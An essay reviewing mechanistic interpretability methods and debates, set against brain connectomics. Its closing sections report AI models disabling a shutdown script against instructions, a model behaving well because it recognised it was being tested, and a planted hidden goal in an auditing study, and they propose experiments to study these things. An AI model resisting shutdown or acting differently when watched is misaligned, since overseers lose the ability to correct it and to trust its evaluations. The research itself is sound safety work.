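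Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits were made of whole heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by about as much as removing another task's circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific to a task but less consistent within it. Checking only whether performance falls after removal may therefore pick out components that the model needs for almost everything.

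In GPT-2 small, the roles of the circuit's main heads are better supported than the choice of which other components belong to the circuit. Wang and colleagues supported the roles with attention patterns, copying tests and patching of specific paths. The choice of other components depends on the sentences tested, the kind of ablation and the score used.

### Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs

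The indirect-object study treated whole attention heads as the parts of the mechanism. But a single component can represent several unrelated properties, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Researchers who want to describe an entire model therefore first look for units that are easier to interpret.

One approach is to train a second network to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of features. This gives a feature dictionary, which approximates a list of activations **x** as

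**x** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₙ**d**ₙ

Each **d** is a fixed direction in the model's activity, and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature on the current input. Training makes most of the strengths zero, so only a few features describe any one input. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they have to work out what each one stands for from the inputs that activate it.

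*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had applied the method to models with billions of weights by mid-2024. It also lists recurring problems. Some features never become active, others duplicate one another or split one property among them, and retraining a dictionary from a different random start can produce different features. A dictionary is therefore more like a classification that the method helps to create than like a connectome, whose neurons are physical objects.

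A dictionary lists features but does not show how they interact. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, show these interactions for one prompt at a time. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, and the links show how strongly each feature raises or lowers the activity of others on the way to the output. The dictionary is meant to cover the whole model, but each graph covers a single prompt, so researchers have to check whether the same features play the same role on other prompts.

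### How a model decides where to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used both tools to study one behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. When the model continues a document whose lines have limited width, it has to start a new line if the next word would not fit. People can see the end of the line, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains.

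In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line is at 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the model should break the line. The team also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model put the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

The researchers first tried to find the mechanism without a feature dictionary. They trained simple classifiers to read quantities they thought might matter from the activations, and patched activations between prompts. They made little progress, and later realised that they had been looking for the wrong quantities. Using an attribution graph built with a dictionary of 10 million features, they then found separate features for the length of the current line, the width of the previous line and the number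 of characters left.

Even then the features were hard to interpret. Dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on text with known line widths.

Ten features represent the current character count. Each is active over a range of counts that overlaps with others, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare them with place cells in animals' brains, each of which is active when the animal is in a particular location. As the count grows, the model's activity moves along a smooth curve, and six dimensions capture most of the variation in that curve. The ten features closely reproduce the average activity for 150 counts, though the reproduced curve has slight kinks.

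Some attention heads compare the character count with the line width. In a simplified picture, both quantities are directions on a circle, with 2 degrees per character. The head's response would be the cosine of the angle between them, which is greatest when the count equals the width and the line is already full. If the head first rotates the count forward by 20 degrees, its response peaks ten characters before the line is full, whatever the width. The fly's PFL neurons use shifted copies of the heading signal for a similar purpose.

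On a simple circle this peak would be so broad that the response 20 characters away would still be 0.77 of its maximum. The model's curve bends through more dimensions, which keeps nearby counts further apart. The model also uses several heads with different offsets. One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the heads together distinguish the two.

Finally, the model compares the space left with the length of the next word. It represents these two numbers in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary calculated from average activity scored 0.91 when used to classify real text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

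Interventions supported this account. Removing the directions that represent the character count worsened the model's predictions mainly where a new line was due. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the activity that represents the count with the average activity for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

The team also used the mechanism to find inputs that would cause the model to make errors. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the line, stopped the model from predicting the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings the team tried had only a moderate effect. The few that were very disruptive mostly came from code or served as separators, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt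 the prediction more.

This is stronger evidence than a high score for a circuit run on its own, because the researchers changed specific quantities and saw the errors they expected. But they did not explain the whole behaviour. They don't know, for example, how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles several plausible next words of different lengths. They relied on features to describe how the model chooses the next word, and found no simpler description.

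### Training networks to have small circuits

Another approach is to change the model instead of the way we describe it. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. With fewer connections, each behaviour should depend on fewer parts.

The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of a set of simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit's components while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. More accurate circuits needed more connections, so a circuit's size depends on how closely it has to match the model.

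A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

These results show that training can make circuits easier to find. But a model trained under different constraints may solve the same task differently, so the results do not show how an existing dense model works. The OpenAI researchers therefore trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between it and an existing dense model. If the translation is accurate enough, a circuit in the sparse model could help explain the dense one.

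### Several explanations that pass the same tests

All these methods can produce a convincing explanation of a behaviour, but another explanation might pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation.

Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

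| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give the same answers but use different intermediate values, so a network's activations should show which method it uses.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each. In the first of two strategies, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read the units of these 85 subnetworks as logical operations that matched the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in all.

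In the second strategy, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could represent the intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced the units' activity with that from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training the same network on several logical operations reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the team could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 subnetworks that worked.

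These totals overstate how many different algorithms fit. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, and many of the subnetworks overlap. The first strategy also tests only whether a subnetwork can do the task alone, not whether it accounts for everything the full network does. Some of these subnetworks would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, because a network that uses two parallel routes would keep working after one was removed. However, the second strategy matched both algorithms perfectly in one network, and that result is harder to attribute to how explanations were counted.

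The ambiguity also differs from the one in the fly, where three models fitted the same synapse counts because nobody knew how strong the connections were. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight and activation, so more data about the network would not have helped them choose among explanations. They would have needed stricter tests of what counts as an explanation.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. They used an automated search that penalised any connection an earlier search had chosen. It produced two subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that always preferred the right name. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the distinct connections across both. When the team repeated the search until it had 20 subnetworks, only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

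The team then found a chain of just three connections that got 86.7 percent of the sentences right with everything else set to zero. It runs from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified that head as a negative name mover, which works against the right answer in the full model. The chain probably succeeds because the head, without its other inputs, cannot select particular words and so lowers the score of every name it receives. The repeated name would then lose the most, leaving the right one ahead. If so, the chain's success is weak evidence of how the full model solves the task.

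The test in this study was also fairly easy to pass, since a subnetwork only had to score the right name above the other one. Chen and colleagues then used a different search method to compare two goals. When the search rewarded only the right answer, the two least similar circuits shared 6 percent of their connections. When it rewarded matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, they shared 34 percent. The more demanding goal made the circuits more alike, but the search still did not find a single circuit.

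Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models solve a task in the same way without choosing among explanations of how they do it. They make variants of each model by altering parts that seem irrelevant to the task, so the variants should still work the same way as the original. If activations are as similar between variants of different models as between variants of the same model, the two models probably share a mechanism.

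Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks built to follow six known algorithms, and it could tell them apart. On the indirect-object task, they compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, another family of language models. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, average similarity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, so an explanation of GPT-2 small may not apply to another model that does the same task. But they used those earlier circuits to decide which parts were irrelevant, so an error in the circuits could affect their comparison.

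## Whether the case for targeted reconstruction carries over to artificial networks

Interpretability researchers disagree about strategy much as connectomics researchers do. Some start from a practical question and study only what helps answer it. Others want to understand networks as completely as possible. A third group wants the field to agree first on what counts as evidence for a mechanism. Lessons from the retina and the fly compass apply to this dispute only where artificial networks resemble brains in the relevant ways.

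### Usefulness or full understanding

In 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new approach. Researchers pick a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that should measure progress toward that goal. They try the simplest methods first.

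The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that produce feature dictionaries. They made the dictionaries reproduce a model's activity more accurately, but could not say what a given improvement meant for understanding the model. They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on dictionary features would handle unfamiliar data better, which turned out to be mostly false.

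Dictionaries did reveal things nobody had been looking for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. The team concluded that dictionaries suit open-ended discovery, but that researchers with a clear question do better to build a dataset for it. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had already scaled back his goal in an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025. He thought detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would be useful alongside other safety techniques.

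Critics worry that this approach rewards the wrong work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, so projects survive if they score well, whether or not they produce understanding. The DeepMind team's definition of a proxy task partly answers this, because the task can be to predict the effect of an intervention. The objection is stronger against the team's aim of finding out within about two weeks whether a direction is working, which could discourage slower projects. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity without such limits.

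Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, has defended the "ambitious" aim of fully understanding how networks work. He points out that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A model that only pretends to share its developers' goals might pass every behavioural test, so researchers may need to look inside it. Gao also expects future models to differ greatly from current ones, and researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will fail.

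Gao argues that ambitious work can measure its progress too. OpenAI's weight-sparse models use about half a dozen small parts for tasks roughly as complex as the indirect-object task, for which Wang and colleagues needed 26 whole attention heads. The sparse circuits also pass a stricter test, in which researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages over the full range of training text instead of over sentences from the same task. But OpenAI trained these models to be easier to interpret, so the comparison does not show equal progress on ordinary models.

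Sceptics doubt that anyone could fully understand a large network, because it has absorbed so much detail about the world. A more modest goal would be the ability to answer any question about it, but even one answer could be wrong if an unnoticed mechanism elsewhere in the network also affects the behaviour being asked about.

The two programmes differ less over targeted studies than their names suggest, since a study of one well-chosen behaviour could serve either. Each sparse circuit that Gao cites explains a single task. He aims to explain a behaviour rigorously, while an exhaustive map is meant to cover every part of a system.

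### Standards for claims about mechanisms

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often claim more than their results support. Reading information from a network's activity does not show that the network uses it. If changing a component changes the network's behaviour, that shows the component matters, but not what it does. Even if researchers know what each component does, they may not know how the components depend on one another.

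Hu and colleagues also want researchers to treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis. Researchers should then check which parts of an explanation still hold under other conditions, for example after retraining the network. At every step, they should ask how much the result depends on the measurement method.

Experiments on zebra finches illustrate the problem with interventions. Temporarily silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing immediately, but the birds recover when researchers destroy the region permanently. The silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor measure of what the region itself contributes. In language models, later components can make up for a removed one, to a degree that varies with the input.

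Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment that distinguished three explanations of how mice keep a planned movement in mind. Before the movement, neurons in a frontal area on both sides of the brain show activity that predicts it. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two sides might keep redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its earlier course. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. The results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and help restore the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

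These standards are compatible with both the pragmatic and the ambitious programme. They help researchers judge an explanation, but not decide which behaviour is worth explaining. Hu and colleagues support the standards with examples from earlier research but do not test whether following them leads to more reliable conclusions.

### How artificial networks differ from brains

Several authors have compared interpretability with connectomics. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists connectomics and the search for network circuits as parallel methods. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, distinguish studying a whole model from studying the neurons behind one behaviour, but leave that choice aside. These comparisons mainly concern what researchers can observe, not which strategy pays better. The differences between brains and artificial networks nevertheless suggest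 an answer:

| Property of artificial networks | Effect on targeted studies | Effect on exhaustive studies |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know every connection | They save work by interpreting fewer parts, not by tracing fewer | The wiring diagram already exists, but its parts still need explaining |
| Interventions are cheap and exact | Researchers can test a precise hypothesis directly | They can test every component, but not every combination |
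| Units often mix features | Researchers may not know which units to follow | A dictionary can suggest more interpretable units |
| There are no established cell types | Findings about a few units may not apply to others | Each unit may need its own explanation |
| Few behaviours have a long history of study | Well-developed rival hypotheses are scarce | A broad survey can suggest hypotheses |

A network's weights mean little until researchers know what the connected units represent. Voss and colleagues, for instance, examined a neuron that detects cars in an image-recognition network. They visualised what its weights respond to at each position and found that it detects windows above wheels. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that because researchers can measure everything in a network, the main obstacle is complexity.

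Researchers studying artificial networks can also return to the same units as often as they like. Chris Olah writes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that it is not unusual to record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of images. Briggman and colleagues had to choose their stimuli before they fixed the retina. Because researchers can test a stored network with new stimuli at any time, they have less reason to collect data for questions they have not yet asked.

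Interventions take little enough compute for broad searches, but not for testing every combination of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so removing each one separately takes 144 runs per sentence. Removing every possible pair takes 10,296 runs, and trying every combination would take about 2 × 10⁴³. Combinations matter because when one head is removed, another can take over its function. Even with perfect access to the network, researchers therefore need some idea of which combinations to test.

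A study of a microprocessor shows how exhaustive tests can mislead. As Seol (2026) recounts in *The Giant Hippocampus*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip with about 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games. Removing certain transistors stopped one game but not another. Those transistors performed general operations that only one of the games needed, so the test made them look specialised for that game.

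Seol concludes that the study lacked a prior theory of what the chip's parts do. The result supports starting with a hypothesis about the computation, but Seol also applies the criticism to activation patching in language models, where it is less convincing. Patching can test whether a signal carries a particular piece of information, whereas removing a transistor shows only whether a program can run without it.

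Targeted studies have their own difficulty, because following the connections of a neuron that mixes features could lead to many unrelated behaviours. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) attributes this mixing to networks having too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Researchers may therefore need a dictionary of features before they can study one behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues used one to investigate line breaks.

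Retraining a dictionary can change its individual features, but Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the broader subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. An explanation based on the subspaces may therefore be more reliable than one based on a particular list of features.

Artificial networks lack cell types, which makes it harder to generalise from a sample. Turner-Evans and colleagues could trace 44 neurons and infer much of the fly's heading circuit because its columns repeat. Some interpretability researchers hope to find similar repetition in features and circuits across models. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size even though the components changed. But Sun and Toneva found differences between GPT-2 and Pythia on the same task, so researchers need to check each case. Repeating a targeted study on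 another model at least takes much less work than recording from and reconstructing another retina.

Targeted studies also assume that a small part of the network explains most of the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues cite some support from pruning studies, in which researchers remove many neurons or connections with little loss of performance. But a pruned network that still works may not use the same mechanism as the original. Voss and colleagues note that neurons have a long tail of small weights, whose combined importance nobody knows.

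Language models lack the decades of physiology that the retinal and fly studies built on, but engineers know the models' architecture, training method and often their training data. In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel asked why a complete brain map would explain the brain when having a language model's weights has not explained the model. Marblestone, whose organisation Convergent Research backs brain mapping, replied that a connectome would narrow down the brain's architecture and learning rules faster than a long series of "bespoke experiments". Engineers already have that information for artificial networks, so his case for an exhaustive map is much weaker for them.

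### Mechanisms nobody asked about

Nautilus describes Lichtman, who advocates exhaustive brain maps, as liking to "shoot first, ask questions later". As in connectomics, the main argument for exhaustive work on artificial networks is that a targeted study can miss mechanisms outside its scope and cannot rule them out. This is a serious objection to relying on targeted studies of language models, because a developer may want assurance that a model has no hidden goal, not just an explanation of one familiar behaviour.

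Jain and Lichtman call the connectome the "foundational blueprint of brain function". Researchers already have the equivalent for an artificial network, its connections and weights, but they cannot read hidden goals directly from these, so they search feature dictionaries instead.

The DeepMind team describes a test of whether researchers can find a mechanism without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. The team says sparse autoencoders have proved useful in such work. But the researchers also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. A broad search can therefore uncover a planted goal, but it is unclear how well it would work without such clues.

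A model could have a goal that researchers fail to find in a dictionary. A dictionary leaves some of the model's activity unexplained, and the DeepMind team notes that larger dictionaries capture concepts in the activity that smaller ones leave out. Even the largest dictionary trained so far could therefore be missing an important feature.

Nanda's target of 90 percent illustrates why looking repeatedly may not help. Suppose a dictionary contains 90 percent of a model's concepts and detects each of these 90 percent of the times the model uses it. The chance of detecting a randomly chosen concept in one use is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If detections in different uses are independent, the chance of detecting it at least once in three uses is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1³), or 89.9 percent. Further uses can't raise the chance above 90 percent, because the dictionary can't detect a concept it doesn't contain.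 A deliberately concealed goal might also be harder to detect than a typical concept.

Researchers can tell more about what is missing from an incomplete connectome than from an incomplete dictionary. Turner-Evans and colleagues, for example, could estimate what share of their neurons' inputs came from cell types they had not traced. Researchers can also measure how much activity a dictionary fails to reproduce, but the DeepMind team does not know how to use that error to determine what the dictionary can miss. Even if the missing activity is small, it might contain a rarely used but important signal.

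Researchers doing a targeted study can sometimes tell that they have missed something. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads because the model still performed well without the name mover heads. If the behaviour disappears instead, researchers have better reason to think they have found a necessary part of every important route, at least for the inputs they tested. This conclusion does not extend to unusual inputs that trigger a different mechanism.

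Exhaustive methods are therefore better at suggesting mechanisms to investigate, but with current dictionaries they have no comparable advantage in proving absence. Researchers need interventions and varied inputs to support even a limited claim of absence, however they first found the mechanism.

### When a targeted study should pay

The studies of biological and artificial circuits suggest four conditions under which a targeted study is likely to repay the effort:

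- **Rival hypotheses.** Researchers need at least two plausible explanations, which the zebrafish study of eye position lacked.
- **Different predicted mechanisms.** The explanations must disagree about something inside the system that simpler evidence cannot settle. In the retina, paired recordings could not distinguish more synapses from stronger ones.
- **An independent measure of function.** Briggman and colleagues had one in their recordings of preferred directions, whereas Kim and colleagues had to borrow the timing of bipolar cells from other experiments.
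- **A test that could fail.** Researchers should decide in advance which result would count against their preferred explanation. A test of whether a small circuit can produce the right answer is weak if many unrelated circuits pass it.

The DeepMind team's investigation of shutdown resistance shows why simpler evidence should come first. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, a series of maths problems and warned it that the system would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. It might have been trying to keep itself running or been confused by conflicting instructions.

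The model's written reasoning suggested confusion. When the team stated clearly that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied. Tracing a circuit would have added little in this case. The AI safety group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instructions, so confusion may not explain the resistance in every model.

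A better candidate for a targeted study comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The DeepMind team reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction in its activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

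The team's explanation is that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. But the team also mentions another possibility, which it considers unlikely. The direction might include concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused misbehaviour the model would not otherwise have shown. The two explanations predict different results:

| Proposed experiment | If test recognition suppressed misbehaviour | If the subtraction caused misbehaviour |
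|---|---|---|
| Use scenarios the model does not recognise as tests, without changing its activity | Misbehaviour appears | Misbehaviour stays near zero |
| Subtract the direction in those same scenarios | Little further change | Misbehaviour increases |
| In the original tests, subtract only the part of the direction unrelated to misbehaviour | Misbehaviour still appears | Misbehaviour falls towards zero |

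For the last experiment, researchers would first estimate two directions from labelled examples. One, **t**, separates tests from real situations in which the model behaves equally well. The other, **m**, separates misbehaviour from good behaviour in otherwise similar situations. They would then remove the overlap:

**t′** = **t** − [(**t** · **m**) / (**m** · **m**)] **m**

In a two-dimensional example, let **t** be (−3, 4) and **m** be (1, 0). Subtracting **t** changes the activity by (3, −4), which includes three units towards misbehaviour. The corrected direction **t′** is (0, 4), so subtracting it changes the activity by (0, −4) without changing the misbehaviour component. In a real model, later layers could still convert the remaining change into misbehaviour. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help show whether any large disturbance has a similar effect.

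The scenarios in the first experiment are the independent measure of function, because they test the model's behaviour without any intervention. If they resemble the original tests and the true rate of misbehaviour is 8 percent, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent scenarios is about 1.5 percent. Writing the scenarios could be harder than running them, because Sonnet 4.5 can recognise text written by a language model. Researchers may need to write them themselves or adapt records of real situations.

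The results might fit neither explanation. For example, the model might behave well in every realistic scenario but still misbehave when researchers subtract **t′** from its activity in the original tests. They would then have reason to search more broadly for what the intervention had changed, and a feature dictionary could help.
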